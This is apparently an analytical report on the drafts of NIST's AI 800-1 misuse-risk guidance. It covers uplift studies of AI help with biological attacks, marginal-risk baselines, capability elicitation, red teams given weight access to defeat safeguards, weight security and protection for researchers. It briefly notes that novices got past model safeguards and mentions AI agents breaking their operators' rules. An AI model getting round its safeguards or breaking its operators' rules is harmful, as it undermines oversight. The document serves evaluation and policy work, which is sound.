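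AISI's changes for open models are scattered through the second draft. The first draft's objective of managing "model theft" fitted developers of these models badly, because they publish their weights. AISI added "if necessary" to the objective's title and explained that only some models require careful storage. It also suggested that developers of open models set up a way to hear about misuse and work with the websites that host their models. In the first draft's deployment practices, AISI had warned that sharing weights can severely limit a company's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. In the second draft, a similar warning appears only in the appendix of example mitigations.

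AISI wrote a section on eight groups in the wider supply chain, from cloud companies and app stores to academics and the public. For example, a cloud company can help protect model weights, and a hosting website can ban harmful uses in its terms of service. The suggestions are mostly short and refer back to the seven objectives.

### What AISI softened

NIST's list of changes leaves out several edits that gave developers more latitude:

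| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Define a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to mitigations and consider the organisation's risk tolerances |
| A release whose risk is not under control | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| A model that available safeguards can't protect | Change the development plan significantly, or don't develop the model | Change the plan significantly, delaying development if necessary |
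| Red teams | Rely on external experts independent of the developer | Treat independence as one factor in choosing the team |
| Who receives information on risk management | Independent recipients who can disclose failings publicly | Other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain |

The loss of the thresholds is probably the most important of these. Under the first draft, Larkfield would have written down a limit for ransomware before training Heron, and anyone who saw the record could later compare that limit with the test results. Under the second, Larkfield records a procedure for choosing mitigations and an argument that they are adequate. It still has to say at release that the risk is within its tolerance, but it could set that tolerance after seeing the results.

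The change in who receives the information also matters. AISI first presented this disclosure as a way to hold developers accountable, and later as a way to advance the science of AI safety. Both aims are worthwhile, but a rival developer has less reason than an independent monitor to publicize a company's failings.

Some edits strengthened the text. In July, AISI recommended testing systems that were "reasonably optimized" for the task, and in January it told developers to maximize performance. It also opened the reporting channels to the public, as well as to employees and contractors. AISI kept the recommendation to halt development over security risks. The appendix of example mitigations still has the heading "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", although the text beneath it now mentions only changing or delaying the plan.

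### How far the changes follow the comments

NIST accepted comments on the first draft until September 9, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). NIST credited its commenters as a group, so linking a change to a particular request is partly guesswork.

The changes in the second draft most closely match industry's comments. In *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, asked AISI to recognize the limits of current measurement and to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. In the second draft, AISI added a footnote conceding that some objectives may be difficult to fully achieve given the state of the science, and that in such cases the practices may serve mainly to make progress towards the objective. This is close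 to what SIIA requested, though AISI didn't use its label. AISI had described every objective as "aspirational" in the first draft and changed the word to "target" in the second. SIIA also objected that AISI treated dual-use models as if they were all alike, and the added language about proportionate measures partly addresses that objection.

Advocates of open models may also have had some influence on the revision. NIST named open models as one of its five main updates, which is consistent with the AI Alliance's account of its own role.

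The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had less success with its main proposal. Its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended rearranging the objectives to follow a model's lifecycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. AISI kept its seven objectives in the same order but added a diagram placing them in the lifecycle. It also reordered the steps within the first objective, so that a developer now forecasts a model's capabilities before writing threat profiles.

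The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked for a mechanism to report misuse after deployment. AISI already recommended sending reports to incident databases, and its second draft goes further by widening the reporting channels. The think tank also wanted AISI to address networks of AI agents, through which misuse of one system can spread to others. The seven objectives still don't cover this risk, though the cyber appendix discusses the separate problem of agents that carry out a whole attack.

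The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the guidance in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It also noted the need for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. These topics were outside the document's scope, and AISI again excluded accidents from the second draft.

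AISI took comments on that draft until March 15, 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, was among the respondents. AISI has not published a third version, where its answers to these comments would appear.

### Still a draft

The misuse guidance appears to be unfinished rather than withdrawn. In late March 2026, NIST's website still presented the second draft, on a page last updated in February 2025. No final version or notice of withdrawal was known as of early October 2026. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post that was later updated, calls the draft an "active and current initiative" as of August 2025, but this is weak evidence of NIST's intentions.

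NIST is now covering related subjects in other documents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the former AISI, renamed again in autumn 2026, has helped write separate guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules during training and testing. NIST is also updating its general guide to handling computer security incidents and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, is considering a second part that would cover harm from AI misuse. Some of the material on monitoring and response could therefore reach a final NIST publication even if the misuse guidance is never finalized.

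NIST AI 800-1 is still a draft, so a company that says it follows the document should specify which version. A developer that set no risk thresholds could have carried out every practice in the January 2025 draft while skipping a central practice of the July 2024 draft.

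## Uplift studies and marginal risk

The most direct way to measure how much a model adds to existing tools is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. Both NIST documents draw on this research. The Profile reports what early studies had found about the models of the time. The misuse guidance tells developers how to run their own studies, and this advice goes out of date much more slowly than the Profile's findings about particular models.

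### How an uplift study works

Marking a model's answers to test questions doesn't show whether a person could use them. In Appendix C of its January 2025 draft, AISI notes that many tasks can't be divided neatly into a part for the model and a part for the human. For those tasks, testing the two together is the only way to get a directly meaningful result.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps beginners plan a difficult laboratory project. It recruits 100 people and randomly assigns them to two groups of 50, so that neither group is likely to be much more skilled than the other. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use the model. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time. Graders then mark each plan against a fixed standard, without knowing which group it came from. If 10 people in the control group succeed and 15 in the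 other group do, success is 1.5 times as common with the model.

With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 percentage points worse with the model to 27 points better. The developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" even though the model might have more than doubled the success rate. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 5 to 15 points better.

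For this reason, AISI recommends in Appendix D that studies be large enough to rule out a worrying effect. It also suggests publishing a power analysis, which calculates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. Its other advice is mostly about making the comparison realistic:

- Participants should have about as much expertise as the attacker in the threat profile. Researchers should test their skills at the start, because people may misjudge their own ability.
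- Participants need time to learn how to use the model, and the two groups shouldn't share information.
- If researchers compress weeks of work into a few hours, they should make the task smaller too.
- Researchers should measure speed, confidence and motivation as well as success. A model might encourage somebody to keep going without improving their work.
- The best performers deserve particular attention, since a few very successful people could pose a serious risk even if the average barely changes.

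Some uplift studies test a single computer task. Others test how well participants can plan a whole attack, from the idea to the release of a weapon, without any physical work. Laboratory studies, in which participants carry out real procedures on harmless substitutes, give the most complete evidence but cost the most.

### The early studies

The first study that NIST cites, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), describes a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had no control group. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in the sciences, asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and pointed the groups to published methods and commercial services. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would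 make pandemic-capable viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Every group had chatbots, so the exercise can't show how much they would have found with a search engine alone. Nobody did laboratory work, and the students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was qualitative and not a rigorous experiment. The exercise is better evidence about chatbot safeguards in 2023, since the chatbots answered most questions freely and one group met no refusals.

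OpenAI added a control group in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each set could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions on each stage of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI scored the answers out of ten. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

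*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND, compared teams planning a biological attack with only the internet to teams that also had a language model. The team members were researchers playing attackers, and each spent up to 80 hours on the planning over seven weeks. Experts then judged how viable the plans were, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

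The OpenAI and RAND studies are much better evidence than the classroom exercise. Both still measured only what people could write down, so they can't show whether anybody could have carried out the plans.

### Compared with what?

The case for comparing a model with existing tools comes partly from a debate about open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people were drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, which sounds alarming, but the same information is on the internet. They argue that what matters is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools.

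"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes assessing marginal risk in six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attacker, then describes the existing risk, and then the existing defences against it. The fourth step is to give evidence that the model adds to that risk, and the fifth is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

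The marginal risk of open models depends heavily on the threat. For finding software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged it to be low, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They based this on the models of early 2024 and assumed the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. For sexual images made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Image editing software had existed for decades, but open models made it much easier for non-experts to target a specific person, and users could easily remove the safeguards.

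When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make those studies wrong. On biological weapons, they cited the OpenAI and RAND results and suggested that access to information might not be the main barrier. Their framework offers no way to weigh marginal risk against benefits, which is an important limit for anyone deciding whether to release a model.

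### What NIST and AISI took from the research

AISI drew mainly on the methods of this research. It cites Kapoor and colleagues where it limits the misuse guidance to marginal risk, and again, along with the RAND study, in Practice 1.3, on the comparison with existing tools. In that practice, AISI also asks developers to account for existing barriers, such as limited access to materials, and to update their estimates as conditions change. Appendix D cites the OpenAI and RAND studies as examples of one type of uplift study. Developers can follow this advice for any model, regardless of what those two studies found about older ones.

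The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted AISI to go further. Its *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) proposed adding groups that use the same model with different levels of safeguards. A developer could then see how much each safeguard reduces the uplift, which a comparison between an unprotected model and the internet can't show. The center also worried that developers might feel pressure to confirm their results by experimenting with dangerous pathogens. AISI had observed that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes, and the center wanted AISI to recommend against the dangerous experiments outright. That recommendation seems right, since a developer might otherwise treat safety as one consideration among several.

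The Profile's entry on CBRN weapons reports the finding from uplift studies that language models provided "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" with planning biological attacks. NIST infers from this that the best models at the time of the studies did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack.

"Minimal assistance" is a stronger claim than "no statistically significant difference". The OpenAI study in particular was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and its experts' scores rose by almost a point out of ten. The evidence was also narrower than the entry's title, since OpenAI and RAND had studied only biological threats, which tells us little about radiological or nuclear ones.

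A comment in *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the draft Profile relied on the RAND result without mentioning that the result applied only to models offered through an API. If the comment describes the study correctly, the omission matters because people can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards or add knowledge.

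To its credit, NIST noted that physical production would still require expertise, materials and infrastructure, and that the effect of AI would depend on which barriers hold attackers back. It also separately treated biological design tools, which are specialised systems that can help design molecules or organisms. NIST links to Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which distinguishes these tools from language models, which mainly give more people access to existing knowledge. Design tools could make new kinds of harm possible, and a study comparing chatbots with search engines can't measure that.

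In the draft, NIST called this risk "CBRN Information", the name that appears in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024). NIST added "or Capabilities" in the final version, and the longer name better fits a risk that includes design tools.

NIST promised to revise the Profile as evidence developed, but the July 2024 text is still the current version, so it continues to present a finding about 2023 models after those models have been superseded. The finding applies only to models "at the time these studies were conducted". A reader who misses that qualification may take it as current and give biological risk less attention than the Profile's other eleven risks. The harm is limited because the Profile's suggested actions still include testing for weapons capabilities, regardless of the early studies' results.

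### What later studies found

The best test of the Profile's claims about physical work took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that were safe stand-ins for the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous requests) switched off.

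The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The two rates were similar, but so few people succeeded that the comparison provides very little evidence of whether AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

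Other measures lean towards a modest benefit:

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but it could have more than doubled the success rate or reduced it by about a quarter. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

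Some of the difficulty was getting useful help from the models. The models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the greatest risk from frontier models. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and the models lacked specialised biological tools. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the participants who completed the core sequence did not show that they could run such a project on their own.

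On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models substantially raised novices' scores, often to expert level or above. The tasks included designing experiments and finding faults in protocols, and the models' safeguards did little to hinder the novices. These results make it hard to maintain that AI provides minimal help beyond a search engine, although the laboratory trial makes clear that high scores on such tasks don't show that somebody could do the physical work.

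The claim about information in the Profile's CBRN entry is therefore out of date. The entry's claim that physical work still requires expertise held up reasonably well against the models of mid-2025, but the trial had too few successes to settle the question, and developers have released more capable models since.

Developers have also had to act before this kind of evidence was available. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to produce CBRN weapons. Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial that began the following month. The trial's results were modest but didn't rule out a substantial effect, so they don't show that Anthropic was wrong to act on a risk it couldn't exclude.

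### The internet or existing models as the baseline

All these comparisons used internet access without language models as the baseline. That was a natural choice in 2023 but is becoming artificial. To create such a control group in 2025, Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show by default. A real attacker would have those summaries and all the models that companies had already released.

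Counting those models is reasonable, since withholding a new one achieves little if a rival's already offers the same help. But a series of small increases can add up. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did. Every developer can report a marginal risk of 10%, but the total increase is about 61%, because 1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61. If each developer tolerates increases of up to 10%, none has a reason to withhold its model, however long the series runs.

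The internet baseline would show the whole increase, but it would also attribute to the fifth developer a risk that mostly came from the other four. It measures how much language models have changed the risk overall, while the other baseline measures how much one more release would change it. Governments probably need the first measurement more, and a company deciding on a release needs both.

AISI's guidance doesn't specify a single baseline for measuring marginal risk. Practice 1.3 includes existing models among the tools to compare against, while Appendix D gives internet use and biological software as example baselines. By choosing different baselines, two developers could follow the guidance, test equally capable models and report very different marginal risks. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for several baselines, including the release of a model through an API.

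Even if existing models count toward the baseline, a developer has to establish which ones an attacker could use. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied its weights, so its abilities stay in the baseline permanently. A company can restrict access to a closed model or improve its safeguards. If the safeguards reliably prevent a kind of misuse, the model shouldn't count as an existing source of help with it. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and the weak safeguards in the 2026 computer-based study support that warning.

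One solution is to run a study with three groups, where one uses only the internet, one an existing model and one the new model. This would be expensive. If the control group succeeded 6.6% of the time, as in the laboratory trial, the study would need more than 300 people per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Few developers could do that before every release, so they will probably keep relying on cheaper tests and use large trials to check whether those tests predict what people can do.

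## Elicitation, safeguard testing, weight security and researcher protection

The cheaper tests that developers use between large trials can mislead them. A model may score badly because it lacks an ability, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt and no tools. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) cites research on this problem in the endnotes to its January 2025 draft, along with work on testing safeguards, protecting a model's weights, and treating outside researchers fairly when they find flaws. Most of this research reached the guidance in a weaker form.

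### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much difference this makes. It built a series of agents, each consisting of a language model inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model repeatedly take actions such as running a command. It then tested the agents on 195 tasks, including repairing faulty servers, building simple web services and answering difficult science questions.

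| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before any fine-tuning, simple scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 as updated in June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| The same June 2023 model, METR's best scaffold | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's fine-tuning made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. A developer that tests a model before fine-tuning it could therefore miss most of what the finished model can do. METR's own improvements added eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Its best scaffold had more tools and generated eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose among those actions.

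METR tentatively concluded that it's hard to dramatically improve a model that has already been competently fine-tuned. Larger improvements may be possible, because METR tried only some of the obvious techniques and couldn't work on the weights directly. It's easier to make a model look worse. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so a company that tests with a popular agent could accidentally underestimate the model.

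Improving a finished model can also be cheap. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as teaching a model to browse the web or asking it to reason step by step. These techniques help with different tasks, so the paper converts their benefits into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the model's performance without the technique.

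In one example, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a further-trained copy of it picked the one most likely to be right. This beat a model trained with about 26 times as much computing power, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques had gains above five. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000, which many groups that could never train a frontier model could afford.

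These gains look much larger than METR's eight points, but the starting points differ. One of the largest gains in the review, more than 3,900 for following instructions, came from the kind of fine-tuning that OpenAI had already given GPT-4 before METR began its work. The estimates are also rough, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and don't have high confidence in individual figures. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to predict such improvements, reports that the data were insufficient and that the compute-equivalent gain has problems as a measure.

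AISI cites both METR and Davidson and colleagues in Practice 5.3, on the margin of safety. METR had suggested such a margin in its example evaluation protocol. Davidson and colleagues had proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider hazardous. The advice in Practice 4.1 to maximize a model's performance in tests also fits METR's results, but AISI cites no source for it, so METR may not be the source.

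The buffer is somewhat weaker in the guidance. A buffer has to sit below a fixed limit, and AISI had removed the first draft's risk thresholds. Developers need only "consider" a margin below whatever risk they are willing to tolerate. AISI also doesn't specify how large the margin should be, although METR says in its evaluation guide that its experiment allows very approximate estimates of how much a model might improve with more elicitation.

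A developer in 2026 couldn't safely rely on either source for the size of the gain. METR's figures describe a model from 2023, and companies have since built some of the techniques into their products. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, work through problems step by step without a special prompt, so their starting scores already include the gain from that technique. METR's method has lasted better than its figures, because a developer can still test a series of increasingly well-equipped agents on unfamiliar tasks. If the scores keep rising, the testers haven't yet found the model's limit.

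### What a cyber test can show

AISI gives its most detailed advice on elicitation in the cyber appendix, where it cites METR's guidelines for dividing tasks into a development set and a test set. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, has 60 hacking exercises for its model Heron. It uses 20 to try out prompts and tools, reads the transcripts to see why Heron failed, and picks the setup that works best. It then runs Heron on the other 40. If Larkfield tuned the setup on all 60, the score would partly reflect how well the setup fitted those exercises, and Heron would probably do worse on new ones.

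The transcripts can reveal failures that have little to do with ability. If Heron keeps trying to open a debugger that isn't there, Larkfield should install one and run the exercise again. AISI suggests giving a model the tools that a human expert would use.

The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If Heron finds a certain flaw in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 88% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Which figure is more relevant depends on the attacker. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can try as often as they can afford, while someone attacking a closely monitored network may get one chance. AISI suggests that testers record or control for cost, so that the test resembles what an attacker would be willing to pay.

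A human baseline records how people do on the same tasks as the model, such as how long an expert takes to finish each one. It shows which tasks are hard and provides a comparison for the model's score. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, AISI adds that the experts need suitable incentives and all their usual tools. Without them, the baseline would be too low, and the model would look closer to expert level than it is.

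Baselines are particularly useful for capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Many cyber benchmarks consist of these challenges, taken from competitions for students or professionals. The challenges are smaller and simpler than real software, and the organisers make them solvable and entertaining. If Heron solves 70% of them, nobody can convert that score into its chance of breaking into a real company.

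The scores are more useful for comparisons. If Heron scores lower than models that are already public, it is unlikely to be much better than they are at finding real flaws. If it can't solve challenges that take an expert 20 minutes, it will probably fail at real tasks that take an expert a week. AISI recommends checking such assumptions with several independent experts.

These inferences, like the comparison with older models on biological tasks, mainly help companies behind the frontier. A company whose model beats every public model and solves nearly all the challenges needs harder benchmarks or direct tests, such as having the model look for flaws in real code or attack a simulated network. In January 2025, AISI noted that few benchmarks covered entire networks or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Old challenges also become less useful when written solutions are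 in a model's training data or an agent can look them up during the test, so AISI suggests keeping some test material private.

### Testing safeguards with more than an attacker's access

Red teams, too, can underestimate what real attackers would achieve. Casper and colleagues (2024) address part of this problem in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings and train it further. Casper and colleagues argue that this allows stronger attacks and a more thorough investigation. They also want auditors to have information such as documentation, details of the training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

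Giving a red team the model's weights can help it find weaknesses that outsiders might discover later, even if real attackers will only have an API. The extra access can partly make up for the team having only a few weeks, when attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

AISI cites Casper and colleagues for this idea in Practice 4.2. Where a gap remains between a red team and a real attacker, AISI suggests compensating by giving the team more access to the model or an easier task. It also recommends finding the minimum access the team needs to succeed. If Larkfield's red team can misuse Heron only with access to the weights, the safeguards may be adequate if Larkfield keeps the model on its own servers but not if it publishes the weights.

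However, AISI did not adopt the paper's main claim. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, while AISI lists extra access among several measures a developer can "consider". A developer could give its red team only API access and still say it had followed the practice. The paper was also about audits, in which outsiders examine a company's work, but AISI now treats independence as only one factor in choosing a red team, so a company could run the whole exercise with its own staff.

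The argument for deeper access still holds in 2026 because the difference in time and resources behind it persists. Knowledge of particular attacks becomes outdated much faster. The attack papers in AISI's endnotes are from 2023 and 2024, and a red team that tried only those attacks today would learn little about how well a current model resists newer ones.

### Weight security

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and proposed five security levels, based on which attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 would stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

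AISI cites this report twice under Objective 3. The first citation supports AISI's advice to consider how sophisticated potential thieves are, and the second supports its advice on preventing anyone from copying large amounts of data out of the company. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, AISI also cites a shorter RAND playbook.

AISI's guidance doesn't include RAND's five security levels. It comes closest in that same appendix, where AISI says that companies may not need "the highest levels of information security" unless they face sophisticated attackers with ample resources. AISI doesn't define the levels or mention that RAND had defined them. In Practice 3.2, it asks only for security that is "commensurate with risk".

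This makes it harder to compare companies. Suppose Larkfield designs its security to stop criminal gangs, and a rival designs for foreign intelligence agencies. Both can call their security commensurate with risk. The guidance suggests that each company keep a summary of its security measures, but that summary may not show which attackers the company expects to stop. On RAND's scale, Larkfield would be at level 3 and its rival at level 4 or 5.

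The omission also weakens AISI's firm rule that a company should "sufficiently" reduce the risk of a break-in before developing a model that relies on confidentiality. RAND's scale would have given AISI a way to define "sufficiently" for different kinds of model. AISI may have left the scale out because it was less than a year old and NIST already had its own catalogue of security controls, which AISI recommends. But the catalogue only lists measures, so a company using it still has to decide which attackers it wants to stop.

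RAND's approach has aged better than a list of measures would, because it defines each security level by the attackers it should stop. The measures needed for a given level will keep changing, partly because AI can help attackers. Security that stopped amateurs in 2024 may not stop amateurs who have a 2026 model, so a company that once reached a level can't assume it still meets it.

### Legal protection and flaw disclosure

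Outside researchers may find problems that a company's own testers miss, but Longpre and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red-Teaming* that companies' terms of service and their enforcement discouraged independent safety research. A researcher who checked whether a model would produce harmful material could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbor, which protects good-faith research from legal action, and a technical one, which protects researchers' accounts.

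Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. In software security, researchers commonly report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before publishing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Cattell and colleagues, adapts this system to AI. The adapted system covers flaws beyond security vulnerabilities and adds an independent panel to adjudicate reports.

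Practice 6.4 draws on both papers. AISI recommends that developers publish a disclosure policy explaining how to report flaws and how the company will respond. The promise not to sue good-faith researchers also covers their accounts if they follow this policy. The practice includes both commitments that Longpre and colleagues wanted, so AISI adopted this research more fully than the other three bodies of research. The payments for flaws in Practice 6.5 depend on the same policy.

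AISI also suggests giving vetted researchers access to versions of a model with fewer safeguards. This brings back some of the deeper access that Casper and colleagues wanted, although AISI describes it as a way to support red-teaming after release.

AISI's version leaves out the independent panel. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in Heron, waits three months without getting a fix, and then publishes. Larkfield could say that she broke its disclosure policy and has lost her protection. Under AISI's guidance, Larkfield writes the policy, decides whether she followed it and runs the complaints process. An independent panel could have heard her side. Even a generous company can promise only that it won't sue, because it doesn't control prosecutors.

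AISI also narrowed the scope by defining a model flaw as an issue that could lead to misuse, so the practice doesn't clearly protect a researcher who finds that Heron treats loan applicants unfairly. This definition fits the limits of the guidance, but it leaves out many of the flaws that Cattell and colleagues had in mind.

Neither proposal depends much on how a model works, so both still apply to the models of 2026. The evidence about individual companies goes out of date sooner. Longpre and colleagues examined terms of service from around the beginning of 2024, and a researcher today would need to read the current ones.

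### Whose work AISI cites

The 111 endnotes in the January 2025 draft contain 148 references, counting repeats:

| Source | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 57 | 39% |
| Governments and international bodies | 50 | 34% |
| Think tanks and nonprofits | 22 | 15% |
| AI and technology companies | 11 | 7% |
| Other | 8 | 5% |

The academic figure is somewhat too high because it includes preprints by people who work outside academia. Davidson, for example, was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he wrote about cheap improvements to models. The government figure includes relatively little research. Three of its 50 references are to Executive Order 14110, and many of the others are to policies or cybersecurity guidance. Five of the 22 references to think tanks and nonprofits are to RAND.

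Objectives 3 to 6 depend heavily on outside research. Of the 16 references in their endnotes, two are to government documents, both NIST security guidance, and none is to a company's safety policy or system card.

Companies probably influenced the guidance more than their 7% suggests. In January 2025, AISI kept its recommendation that developers list the ways people might misuse their models, but removed the endnote crediting four companies' safety frameworks. Only Anthropic's framework is still in the endnotes, and AISI cites it for a different point, about forecasting how much a model might improve after release with better tools.

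## The institute under two administrations and three names

The January 2025 draft of the misuse guidance was the last version AISI published before Donald Trump returned to office. Over the next two years, the institute changed its name twice and received a new mandate. Its staff and methods changed less, or at least less visibly, so the new names are a poor guide to how its work changed.

| Name | In use | Purpose, as the government described it |
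|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Until June 2025 | Build the science needed for safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Be industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | From autumn 2026 | The same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |

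### What the revocation cancelled

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. His party had promised this in its 2024 platform, which The National quotes in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The party called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas", and promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing".

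The revocation cancelled the instructions behind the two NIST documents but didn't withdraw anything NIST had already published. The Profile was finished, and NIST could keep it on its website without the order. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) was even less vulnerable because it cites as its basis a 2020 act of Congress, which a president can't revoke.

The misuse guidance was more vulnerable because it was unfinished. AISI kept the comment period open until March 15, almost eight weeks after the revocation, so it evidently didn't regard the draft as void. But the order that had called for the guidelines was no longer in force, and the October 2024 presidential memorandum that AISI had also cited came from the same outgoing administration. Finishing the document now depended on whether the new leadership wanted it.

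### Staff and research partners in early 2025

Axios (2025) reported on February 20 that the administration was targeting AISI in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. Most of AISI's staff were probationary because the institute was new. At an AI summit in Paris the previous week, to which AISI's employees were not invited, Vice President Vance had said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

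Fortune (2025) quoted Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy. He argued that the cuts would save a trivial amount and deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. He qualified his criticism with "if confirmed", and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had answered Fortune's questions by publication. These reports show that the institute was under threat, but not how many people it lost.

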